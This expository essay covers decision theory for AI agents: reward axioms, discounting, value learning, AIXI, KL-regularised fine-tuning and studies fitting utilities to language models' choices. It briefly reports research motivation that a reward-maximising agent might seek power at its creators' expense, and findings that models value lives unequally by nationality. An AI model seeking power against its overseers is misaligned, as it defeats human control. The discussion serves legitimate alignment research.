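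These formulas cover finite histories. To compare two plans that run forever, Bowling and colleagues require one to be at least as good as the other at every length from some point on. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats this as an assumption about how preferences over plans relate to preferences over outcomes, and leaves alternatives to future work. Under this assumption, an agent that can compare any two finite histories may still be unable to compare two plans. For example, if one plan's total reward alternates forever between 1 and 0 while another's stays at 0.5, neither plan is at least as good as the other.

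### Which histories the agent must rank

If an agent satisfies the axioms, we can work out its rewards and discounts from a small number of its preferences. Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm that ranks the empty history, each single step, and each step followed by itself, which is 81 histories if there are 40 possible steps. Standard gambles then measure the utilities of these histories. Since u(t) = r(t) and u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t) · r(t), the discount γ(t) is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. If u(t) is 0, this division fails, and we must put a different step after t to find its discount.

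The theorem still assumes preferences over all lotteries over finite histories. The histories include ones that the environment could never produce, because Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to the environment. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) has the agent rank prospects instead. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy, which is a plan for what to do in every situation that might follow. One reason he gives is that when an agent takes a terrible risk and escapes unharmed, it is unclear whether to judge that history by what happened or by what could have happened. A prospect includes both possibilities.

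This choice affects what discounts are possible. If recovering from a cold makes every later breakfast count 1.5 times as much, recovery has a discount of 1.5. Economists had argued that a discount can't exceed 1, because we could put the same step in front of a history repeatedly until its utility exceeded any limit. Pitis replies that some of these histories are impossible, and that an agent need not have preferences about them. Nobody can recover from a cold repeatedly without catching another in between. His own example is a chess program, which shouldn't have to evaluate a game in which the same pawn makes the same opening move every turn. His axioms allow discounts above 1 if the future is discounted in the long run. If catching a cold has a discount of 0.5, catching one and recovering has a combined discount of 0.75.

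However, an agent only chooses between prospects that start from its current state. To compare prospects with different starting states, Pitis imagines a choice made before the agent knows where it will start. He admits that such preferences are hard to observe. His theory needs them much as Savage's theory needs constant acts, which no one can choose.

### Preferences that rewards can't express

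Many reinforcement learning systems use the same discount at every step, and Pitis shows that this excludes some reasonable preferences. In his example, someone walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100.

To complete the example, suppose that heading straight for the low path is worth 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high one, and that waiting one step first lowers either value by 10. With a fixed discount γ, a step along the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 80γ, because taking one step and then heading down is worth 70. Staying on the middle path forever is then worth (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ), which equals 80 − 10/(1 − γ). By the same reasoning, staying on the high path is worth 70 − 10/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, these values are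 −20 and −30. Whatever the discount, the high path comes out 10 worse than the middle one, when it should be 50 better.

Letting the discount differ between steps solves the problem. A step along the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and a step along the high path a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5. Alternatively, we can keep the fixed discount and accept that it ranks some inferior plans wrongly. Pitis proves that there is always a reward that, with a fixed discount, gives the best plan its correct value. But a bounded agent may never find the best plan, and then the errors in how the other plans are valued matter.

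Separate discounts don't help a cook who likes variety. Suppose he prefers an omelette followed by porridge to two omelettes, and porridge followed by an omelette to porridge twice. Let O and P be the steps of eating an omelette and eating porridge. His two preferences require

r(O) + γ(O) · r(P) > r(O) + γ(O) · r(O)
r(P) + γ(P) · r(O) > r(P) + γ(P) · r(P).

With positive discounts, the upper line implies that porridge has the higher reward and the lower line implies that the omelette does, so no Markov reward can satisfy both. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, gives an example with the same structure, in which an agent should take different actions in two states. Bowling and colleagues show that this example violates their new axiom. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) mentions habits as another case, because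 what someone consumes now may change how much they enjoy consuming it again later.

The cook can restore the axiom by including yesterday's breakfast in today's state. A reward machine is a small device that does this by tracking the relevant past, as *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) explains. The machine changes state when certain propositions become true, and the reward depends on its state and on what happens next. The cook needs only three machine states: no breakfast yet, omelette last time, and porridge last time.

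Pitis's more general solution treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and the agent ranks all future plans the same way after both. But there may be infinitely many such states, even if the environment has only a few, because the cook must remember every detail of the past that affects what he wants next.

Better memory doesn't help if preferences violate independence. Suppose a cook wants the best breakfasts while wasting at most one egg a week on average. Plan X is worth 5 and wastes one egg, plan Y is worth 8 and wastes two, and plan Z is worth 3 and wastes none. He prefers X to Y because Y wastes too much. But he prefers an even chance of Y or Z to an even chance of X or Z, because the first lottery is worth 5.5 and wastes only one egg on average, while the second is worth 4. A fixed penalty for each wasted egg can't reproduce both choices, since the first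 requires a penalty above 3 and the second requires one below 3. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about constrained decision problems in general.

Other agents violate continuity, for example by refusing to give up even a little safety for a better breakfast. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) represents such preferences by giving each step a list of rewards, ordered by importance. The agent compares totals for the most important reward and considers the next one only if there is a tie. This method still requires complete preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis also excludes goals that an agent can't compare.

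### Learning values instead of scoring histories

Even if 80 numbers determine every utility, an agent that wanted to evaluate a plan by going through histories might have 10³² of them to average over. A value function avoids this by giving each situation the expected utility of what follows if the agent carries on with its plan. In symbols,

V(s) = E[r + γ · V(s′)],

where E is the average over what might happen next, r is the reward for the next step and s′ is the situation it leads to. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that, if preferences are memoryless and the environment's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action, some best plan depends only on the current state. (They assume that the expected utilities of endless histories exist.) The agent can therefore ignore how it got there.

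Suppose a carton of eggs is either fresh or old. A fresh carton provides a breakfast worth 1 and has a 0.2 chance of becoming old overnight. An old carton provides a breakfast worth 0.5 and stays old. With a discount of 0.9, the two values are

V(old) = 0.5 + 0.9 × V(old) = 5
V(fresh) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.8 × V(fresh) + 0.2 × 5] ≈ 6.79.

These two numbers summarise an unlimited number of possible histories.

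The cook can learn these values without knowing the 0.2 chance that a fresh carton will be old by the next morning. Suppose he already knows that an old carton is worth 5 and guesses that a fresh one is worth 6. He has a breakfast worth 1 and finds the next morning that the carton is still fresh. From this he calculates a new estimate of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so he might move his guess a tenth of the way there, to 6.04. If the carton had become old, the estimate would have been 5.5, and he would have lowered his guess to 5.95. With smaller and smaller adjustments over many mornings, his guess approaches 6.79. This method is called temporal-difference learning. When there are too many situations to list, programs use neural networks to estimate the values.

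A value function resembles Jeffrey's desirabilities, because the agent can have the average without having utilities for the histories it summarises. But the agent can't use its guesses to correct each other without outside information, which the rewards provide here. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it presses a button infinitely often and 0 otherwise. No single press changes this utility, so every reward is 0. With no discounting, the equation requires only that the value of each situation equal the average value of what comes next. Values of 0 everywhere and values of 1 everywhere both satisfy this, and no amount of experience would show the agent which is right.

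Bowling and colleagues distinguish two sources of reward. The agent may be able to calculate the reward from its own observations, as the cook can when he tastes his omelette. Alternatively, a designer with their own preferences may supply it, possibly using information the agent doesn't have. The agent then learns to predict the designer's signal, and how well that signal reflects the designer's goals depends on the designer.

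### When the predictor leaves the future undefined

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner. It considers a very broad class of environments with computable descriptions, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the total reward with a utility function on histories, partly because an agent that maximises reward might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose.

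The utility function must be continuous, meaning that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. This guarantees that a best plan exists. It excludes preferences like the one about ever pressing a button, and preferences for which waiting another day is always slightly better.

Some of the programs AIXI uses to predict observations will predict a few and then run forever without predicting another, and no general method can identify them all in advance. The probabilities of the possible next observations may therefore sum to less than 1. Before the agent can calculate an expected utility, it has to interpret the missing probability.

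Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action 1 always yields a reward of 1. Action 2 yields a reward of 2, but half the time the predictions stop before the reward arrives. The rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Three interpretations give the following values:

| What the agent assumes when predictions stop | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It dies and receives nothing more | 1 | 2/3 |
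| It receives the lowest possible reward, 1, from then on | 1 | 4/3 |
| It ignores the missing probability and rescales the rest to sum to 1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent should therefore choose action 1 if missing probability means death, but action 2 under either of the other interpretations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how to assign the missing probability to an extra symbol. This makes the probabilities sum to 1, but a utility function would still have to assign a value to histories ending in that symbol.

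The middle row treats the missing probability as ignorance. The agent considers every way of distributing it among possible futures and uses the lowest expected utility, much as an infra-Bayesian agent does. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same value as treating the missing probability as death. But if all rewards are negative, death with a value of 0 is the best possible outcome, and researchers have studied the resulting suicidal behaviour.

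Wyeth and Hutter don't know of any strong argument for equating missing probability with a chance of death, but they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. A mathematical advantage of the pessimistic interpretation is that, for suitable utilities and beliefs, a program can approach the value of the best plan from below, as it can with Chaitin's constant. This can be impossible under the death interpretation. No bounded agent could run either version in full, because AIXI considers infinitely many environments.

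### Matching a target distribution

So far, the agent has ranked probability distributions by their expected utility. In some theories, the agent's preferences are themselves a probability distribution, and the agent tries to make outcomes match that distribution. In active inference, a neuroscience theory associated with Karl Friston, the agent chooses policies that reduce the divergence between the outcomes it predicts and the outcomes it prefers (*Active inference*, 2019). *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) describes KL control, a related engineering method that minimises such a divergence directly.

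The letters KL stand for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced this measure of how far one distribution is from another. If q is the distribution that the agent's plan produces and p is the target, the divergence is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log[q(x)/p(x)] = Σ q(x) · log q(x) − Σ q(x) · log p(x).

The entropy of q, written H(q), is −Σ q(x) · log q(x). It measures how spread out q is. Substituting it gives

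KL(q‖p) = −[Σ q(x) · log p(x) + H(q)].

Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising the expected log-probability of the outcome under the target plus the entropy of the outcome distribution. The first term is an ordinary expected utility, with log p(x) as the utility of x. The entropy term makes this agent different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

Suppose a cook's target is an omelette with probability 0.8 and porridge with probability 0.2. Using natural logarithms, we get:

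| Breakfast | Expected log-probability | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omelette for certain | −0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| Porridge for certain | −1.609 | 0 | 1.609 |
| Omelette 0.8, porridge 0.2 | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The cook prefers an omelette to porridge, but he prefers the mixture to either one for certain, which violates independence. The mixture gives him an omelette with probability 0.8 and porridge otherwise, so it differs from a certain omelette only when it gives him porridge. Since he prefers an omelette to porridge, independence requires him to prefer the certain omelette to the mixture.

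This cook's objective favours unpredictable breakfasts, which is different from favouring variety. Suppose he applies the target separately to each of five mornings, and plans to have omelettes on four of them and porridge on Friday. He knows each breakfast in advance, so the divergences add up to 4 × 0.223 + 1.609 = 2.50. Five certain omelettes give only 5 × 0.223 = 1.12, so the objective ranks this planned variety below having the same thing every day. If he wants porridge one day in five, a utility function on whole weeks would represent him better.

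We can turn any utilities into a target by making p(x) proportional to e^(k·u(x)), where k is a positive number. The agent then maximises k times its expected utility, plus entropy. Unlike in expected utility theory, the unit of utility matters. Multiplying the cook's utilities by ten would change the target odds from 4:1 to 4¹⁰:1, or about a million to one.

The same trade-off affects the decision about the sixth egg. Each of the three acts has two possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so each has the same entropy. A cook who had to pick a single act would therefore rank them as before. But if he can randomise between them and k is 10, he does best to use the bowl about 55% of the time, the saucer 41%, and throw the egg away 5%. Even the worst act gets some probability, because it adds to the spread of outcomes.

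### Noise, information and two kinds of lottery

Active inference doesn't always reward randomness. Its usual objective, the expected free energy, adds a term called ambiguity to the divergence. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent expects its observations to be given the hidden state of the world. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) shows that the objective reduces to the KL control objective when ambiguity is 0.

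Suppose the breakfast is random even given the hidden state. The mixture then has a divergence of 0 and an ambiguity of 0.500, for a total of 0.500, which is worse than the 0.223 for a certain omelette. The ambiguity cancels the benefit of entropy and leaves an ordinary expected utility. If a hidden state instead determines the breakfast, the cook learns what that state was by eating it, so the ambiguity is 0 and the mixture is best. The objective then rewards the cook for learning. Whether the agent violates independence can therefore depend on which variables are hidden states in its model.

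*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) reconciles an entropy bonus with expected utility by distinguishing two kinds of randomness. An outside lottery selects one of the agent's plans before the agent starts, and the plan itself may include random choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to the outside lotteries, and a plan's value can include a bonus for the randomness within the plan.

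If an outside lottery picks a guaranteed omelette for the cook with probability 0.8 and guaranteed porridge otherwise, the average cost is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500. This is worse than the 0.223 for a guaranteed omelette, as independence requires. If the cook randomises between the breakfasts himself with the same probabilities, the cost is 0. These results don't contradict each other, because the two are now different options, but the theory no longer treats options with the same chances of the same breakfasts as equivalent.

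Some researchers doubt that preferences should take the form of a target distribution. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) raises this question and points to control as inference, which doesn't require specifying a target in advance. This method starts with a distribution p₀(x) over what would ordinarily happen and conditions it on the agent succeeding. If the probability of success given x is proportional to e^(k·u(x)), the probability of x given success is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(k·u(x)). The target is thus derived from the starting distribution and the utilities.

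### Fine-tuning language models

Developers often use the same mathematics to fine-tune language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A common objective rewards answers that people would rate highly but penalises the model for moving too far from the original. If p₀ is the original model's distribution over answers and q is the fine-tuned model's, training tries to maximise

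Σ q(x) · r(x) − β · KL(q‖p₀),

where r(x) is the reward for answer x and β sets the strength of the penalty. Let p*(x) = p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β)/Z, where Z is the number that makes these probabilities sum to 1. Substituting p* into the objective turns it into

β · log Z − β · KL(q‖p*).

Z doesn't depend on q, so maximising the objective is the same as matching the target p*.

Suppose the original model gives two possible answers equally often, one with a reward of 1.386 and the other with a reward of 0, and β is 1. The target probabilities are then 0.8 for the better answer and 0.2 for the worse one. Always giving the better answer scores 0.693, always giving the worse one scores −0.693, and the target mixture scores 0.916. The mixture therefore scores 0.223 more than the better answer alone and 1.609 more than the worse one alone, the same differences as in the breakfast example. So a model that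 gives the worse answer a fifth of the time may be optimal under its training objective. As β decreases, the target moves towards always giving the better answer.

The 0.8 alone doesn't determine the rewards. If the original model already gave the better answer 80% of the time and both answers had the same reward, the target would also be 0.8 and 0.2. The target depends only on the sum of log p₀(x) and r(x)/β, up to an additive constant. So an observer who knows only how often the fine-tuned model gives each answer can't separate what training rewarded from what the original model was already likely to write. The husband in Aumann's example posed a similar problem, since his bets depended only on the product of probability and utility.

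Calculating Z directly would require going through every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and parts of words, there are about 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹ answers of length 100. Training doesn't need Z, because it can estimate the objective by sampling answers from the current model, obtaining a reward for each, and comparing the probabilities that the two models give to that answer. Each probability is a product of 100 next-word probabilities, which the models already calculate. Training may still miss good answers that the model almost never samples.

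## Language models: utilities fitted to choices between sentences

Fine-tuning doesn't give a language model an explicit ranking of outcomes, so researchers try to infer one from its choices. They describe two outcomes, ask the model which it prefers, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and look for utilities that would explain the answers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted about 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. But offering the models highly ranked outcomes as a reward for good work did not improve their work.

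They used a method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to 23 older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

### From answers to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed language models two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", requiring a one-letter answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, because the answers vary at random and may depend on which option comes first.

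They then fitted a random utility model, which lets the utility of an option vary from one occasion to the next. In their version, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of option x follows a normal curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). On each occasion, the language model picks whichever option happens to have the higher utility. The probability that it picks x over y is then

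P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²]),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z.

Suppose a language model chooses "You have a six-egg omelette" over "You have a five-egg omelette" in 16 of 20 answers. We set both standard deviations to 1, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does for all its options. Since Φ(0.84) is 0.8, the gap between the two means must be 0.84 × √2 = 1.19. If the model also chooses the five-egg omelette over porridge in 15 of 20 answers, the gap between those means is 0.95. The six-egg omelette's mean is then 2.14 above porridge's, so the model should choose the six-egg omelette over porridge about 94% of the time, which we can check by asking it to choose between them.

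The choice probabilities also depend on the standard deviations. If the five-egg omelette had a standard deviation of 3 and the gap were still 1.19, the model would choose the six-egg omelette only 65% of the time.

500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of them, mostly pairs that seemed close in utility, and used the answers to estimate a mean and a standard deviation for each outcome, 1,000 numbers in all. Their method measures the size of a gap in utility by how consistently the language model chooses one option over the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory measures it by choices between gambles, so the two methods may give different results.

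### How well the utilities fit

To test the fit, Mazeika and colleagues predicted the answers for pairs they had not used. They compared GPT-4o with a program that answered at random:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the more popular option | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Correct predictions for new pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Chance that three options form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

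In a cycle, the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. (The paper gives the logarithms of these chances. It also states that cycles fall below 1% for the largest models.)

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. The share of choices predicted correctly rose with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects (correlation 0.76). Cycles were also rarer in models with higher scores (correlation −0.79 between the score and the logarithm of the probability of a cycle).

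These results are much better than chance, but they are a fairly easy test of utility. A prediction counts as correct if it identifies the more popular option, so the test checks only the order of the utilities, not the size of the gaps between them. The test also uses random pairs from a list that includes both a gift of a kayak and an asteroid that devastates the earth. Many pairs like that would be easy to predict from a rough ranking.

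Zhou and Ackerman fitted separate utilities to four kinds of outcome for each of seven models, making 28 fits. The least accurate fit predicted 88.9% of the new choices. Choices about saving the lives of people of different religions were the most predictable, at 98.6% on average, and choices between policy proposals were the least, at 92.1%. The outcomes about religions, countries and animals all specified a number of lives saved, so a preference for larger numbers may explain part of the accuracy of those fits.

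### Lotteries

A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to show that a model maximises expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added lotteries to the list, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, as for any other option, and compared that utility with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes.

For example, suppose $100 has a fitted utility of 0.4 and getting nothing has −0.6. A lottery with a 50% chance of each should have a utility of −0.1. If its fitted utility is 0.1, the error is 0.2. The average error was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between error and MMLU score.

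This test is stricter because it depends on the gaps between utilities. A language model could satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and still fail the test, if the consistency of its answers didn't reflect the gaps that its choices between gambles imply. The shrinking error is therefore some evidence that the two scales agree in the better models.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) directly tests all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. For continuity, the researchers vary the chances in a lottery and check whether the model switches between the lottery and a sure outcome at a single point. But in the tests of continuity and independence, they instruct the model to maximise money. Passing these two tests therefore shows that a model can follow this instruction consistently, but not that it has consistent preferences of its own.

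*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scores models on six axioms using choices between financial portfolios, and concludes that they largely conform. Continuity scores were at the maximum wherever they were available, as were the scores for preferring more to less. Models scored lowest on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change how the model compares the first two. Questions with only two options can't reveal violations of this axiom, so utilities fitted to pairs may not predict choices among three or more options.

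### One ordering or several

The Thurstonian fit assumes that a language model has a single ordering of the options and departs from it only by chance. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested this assumption on five models, using moral dilemmas of varying severity presented in two orders. Each model faced 12 sets of dilemmas, giving 60 cases. The choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 cases. The model followed such a ranking decisively in only eight cases, choosing the higher principle at least 90% of the time, and six of those cases were from GPT-5.2. No model's choices fitted a single ranking in all 12 sets.

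Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for inconsistencies in language models' choices that were too large to be due to chance. They gave seven open-weight models every pair of items from each of four 50-item lists. Depending on the list, the models had to choose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit.

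The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses x over y and y over z, each at least half the time, it must choose x over z at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. Every model violated this condition by more than chance would explain, even with the wording and the order of the options fixed.

This doesn't strictly refute the fit in *Utility Engineering*. The condition follows if every option's utility varies in the same way, but Mazeika and colleagues let the standard deviation differ between options. Suppose the utilities of x, y and z have means of 1.2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula then implies that the model chooses x over y 53% of the time, y over z 92% of the time, and x over z only 65% of the time, which violates the condition.

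Even unequal standard deviations can't produce a true cycle, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example of an apparent cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's choices. The model favoured sacrificing a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If more samples confirmed this pattern, no set of Thurstonian utilities could fit it.

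They suggest that such a model has several orderings and uses one of them at random each time. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

- omelette, porridge, toast
- porridge, toast, omelette
- toast, omelette, porridge

It then chooses an omelette over porridge, porridge over toast, and toast over an omelette, each two-thirds of the time. Each ordering is transitive, but together they produce a cycle. The cook with several utility functions had no preference when those functions disagreed, whereas this model always chooses, using whichever ordering it happens to use at the time.

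In most cases, a mixture of orderings predicted new choices at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The number of orderings needed varied widely. On the moral dilemmas, it was one for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

Different orderings sometimes reflect confusion about facts rather than different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in population among the 50 cities in two of its orderings, which had a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its main ordering. Chawla and colleagues also concede that they can't distinguish several orderings from a single one with errors correlated across questions. The models they tested were fairly small, and larger ones may be more consistent, as *Utility Engineering* would predict.

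### Order, wording and forced choice

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever option was listed first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it must pick a letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" instead. Averaging over the two orders turns either habit into a 50% preference for each option, and the fitted utilities then predict new choices much better.

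*Sparks of Rationality* treats the same behaviour as a failure of completeness. Savage's small-bonus test could help decide between these interpretations. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose the money once we raised the amount slightly. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,500 and $4,000, it would seem to have no settled preference over that range. The three published amounts are too far apart to distinguish the two interpretations.

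Some models favour one position even when the options are the same. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested for this with two identical portfolios, where a model that treated them equally would score 1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the best score among the base models, 0.836.

Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the option labels and put long software-engineering logs before the question. The resulting utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly with the originals, which is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable. But the correlation could be high across hundreds of very different outcomes even if rewording reversed many preferences between outcomes of similar value, where wording is most likely to matter. Blume and colleagues' theory would permit such reversals in an agent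 that doesn't recognize that two wordings describe the same outcome.

Some systems turn a person's description of what they want into a utility function by asking a language model for numbers instead of choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that no single utility function, measured in dollars, can reproduce these numerical judgements. The judgements are about someone else's preferences, so they may be inconsistent even if the model's own choices aren't.

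### From stated preferences to behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire, to try to show that models act on their utilities. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences don't depend entirely on the two-option format, but the models still only said what they would choose in a hypothetical situation.

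Zhou and Ackerman had models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which of the two pieces was better, without knowing which outcome each piece was written for.

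| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize or low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Description of the model as "world-class" or as "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.5% |

The first comparison used 8,400 pairs of prompts, and its 95% confidence interval was 48.7% to 53.6%. The effect of a preferred prize is therefore close to zero, or at least much smaller than that of calling the model "world-class". The other rows show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference.

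Zhou and Ackerman also found that high-ranked prizes produced no better work than no prize. This counts against the objection that the models had reason to try hard either way because even the low-ranked prizes were often good, with many involving saving lives. Another possible explanation is that the models didn't believe the sponsor, or didn't expect extra effort to improve their chance of winning. An expected utility maximiser with those beliefs would ignore the prize too. The harmful prizes did affect the work, so the models weren't ignoring the sponsor altogether, but they may have responded to the harmful request itself rather than to its likely consequences.

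Preferences may predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

### Outcomes or propositions

*Utility Engineering* describes its 500 sentences as outcomes. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, but "You receive a kayak" leaves out most of this. It doesn't specify whether there is a lake nearby or who "you" are, which is unclear when the reader is a language model. The sentence is true in many possible worlds, some much better than others.

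The fitted numbers therefore look more like Jeffrey and Bolker's desirabilities, which measure how good it would be to learn that a proposition is true. This is an inference from how the experiments work, and Mazeika and colleagues don't make it. Their prompt fits either interpretation, since they call the options "observations" but ask which "implied state of the world" the model prefers.

The paper reports a limitation that supports the inference. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may give "cancer has been cured" a fairly low utility. If the sentence were a complete outcome, the model's beliefs about the present shouldn't affect its utility. In Jeffrey's framework, we should expect this effect. A proposition the agent is already certain of is no news to it, so it has the same desirability as a tautology, however wonderful the cure is.

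A defender of von Neumann and Morgenstern could reply that each sentence stands for a lottery over complete outcomes, with probabilities supplied by the model. The sentence's utility is then the expected utility of that lottery, which equals the sentence's desirability. This interpretation is consistent, but it assumes that the model has utilities for complete outcomes, which no one has measured and which the fitted numbers don't require.

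The choice of interpretation affects what the results mean. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculate such exchange rates by fitting a · ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If a were 0.5 for both countries and b were 1.15 higher for Japan, saving one Japanese life would have the same utility as saving ten American lives, because 0.5 × ln(10) ≈ 1.15. Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*.

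If the options are propositions, b may include more than the value of a life. A sentence about saving people in a particular country might lead a model to assume things about their age or whether anyone else would have saved them. The exchange rate would then combine the model's values with its assumptions. Researchers could check this by specifying those details and seeing whether the rates change. If they don't, it becomes more likely that the model values the lives themselves differently, which is the simpler and more worrying explanation.

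### A test for "A or B"

Researchers could test whether a language model's utilities fit Jeffrey and Bolker's averaging formula. If A and B can't both be true, the value of "A or B" should be the average of their values, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

Let A be "the cook breaks the egg into the bowl and it is good", B be "the cook breaks the egg into the bowl and it is rotten", and C be "the cook breaks the egg into the bowl, and it is either good or rotten". Suppose the utilities fitted to a language model's choices are 1 for A and 0 for B. If the model assigns A nine times the probability of B, the utility of C should be 0.90. If we then add to every prompt that the egg floats, and the model now assigns A and B equal probability, the utility of C should fall to 0.50. The utilities of A and B should not change, provided that floating matters only as a sign of rot.

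To run this test, researchers would have to measure the model's probabilities separately, for instance by having it choose between bets. They would also have to present "A or B" as news, so that the model doesn't take it as an offer to choose whichever it likes. Researchers can check whether "A or B" ranks between A and B from the model's choices alone. Its exact position also depends on the fitted scale, so an error in that position might mean that the consistency of the model's answers is a poor measure of desirability.

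None of these studies ran the test in this form. The closest is an experiment in *Utility Engineering* that used lotteries whose probabilities the model had to infer. GPT-4o and other capable models gave "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" a utility roughly equal to the average of their utilities for wins by the individual candidates. The formula for desirability predicts this, because a win by a Democrat is a win by one of those candidates. The error again shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.68.

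Another experiment in the same paper used 20 short stories. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and then either gets promoted or burns out and leaves. He gets promoted 70% of the time if he works hard and 20% of the time if he doesn't. In more capable models, the utilities of Bob's two starting points came closer to the probability-weighted averages of the values of the two endings. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. This suggests that the models value "Bob works hard" partly for what they expect to follow from it. But the researchers chose the values of the endings to give the best fit, which makes this a weaker test than measuring every value independently.

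If a model passed the test, that would be evidence against the view that each sentence has a fixed utility, whatever the model believes. The model could still have utilities for complete worlds, because averages of those utilities obey the same formula.

### Fitting utilities and computing them

A language model may choose as if it were maximising expected utility without calculating it. It might have learned from human writing that people generally prefer $5,000 to a coffee mug, and answer accordingly. Its answers may also reflect habits from before fine-tuning, such as a tendency to answer "A".

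Mazeika and colleagues looked for utilities inside the models. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting an option's fitted utility from the numbers inside the network as it processes the sentence. For Llama 3.2 1B, the probes did little better than chance. For Llama 3.3 70B, they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

So one can calculate the utilities from information inside the larger model. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to its choices, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose. A probe might detect how pleasant a sentence sounds, which would correlate closely with utility even if the model chose in some other way. A better test would alter the numbers the probe reads and check whether the model's choices change as the altered utilities predict.

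Even if a model does calculate a utility for each sentence, it can't do so by going through possible worlds one at a time, because it has only a fixed amount of computation to produce its single-letter answer. It must use some shortcut to evaluate a sentence like "You receive a kayak".

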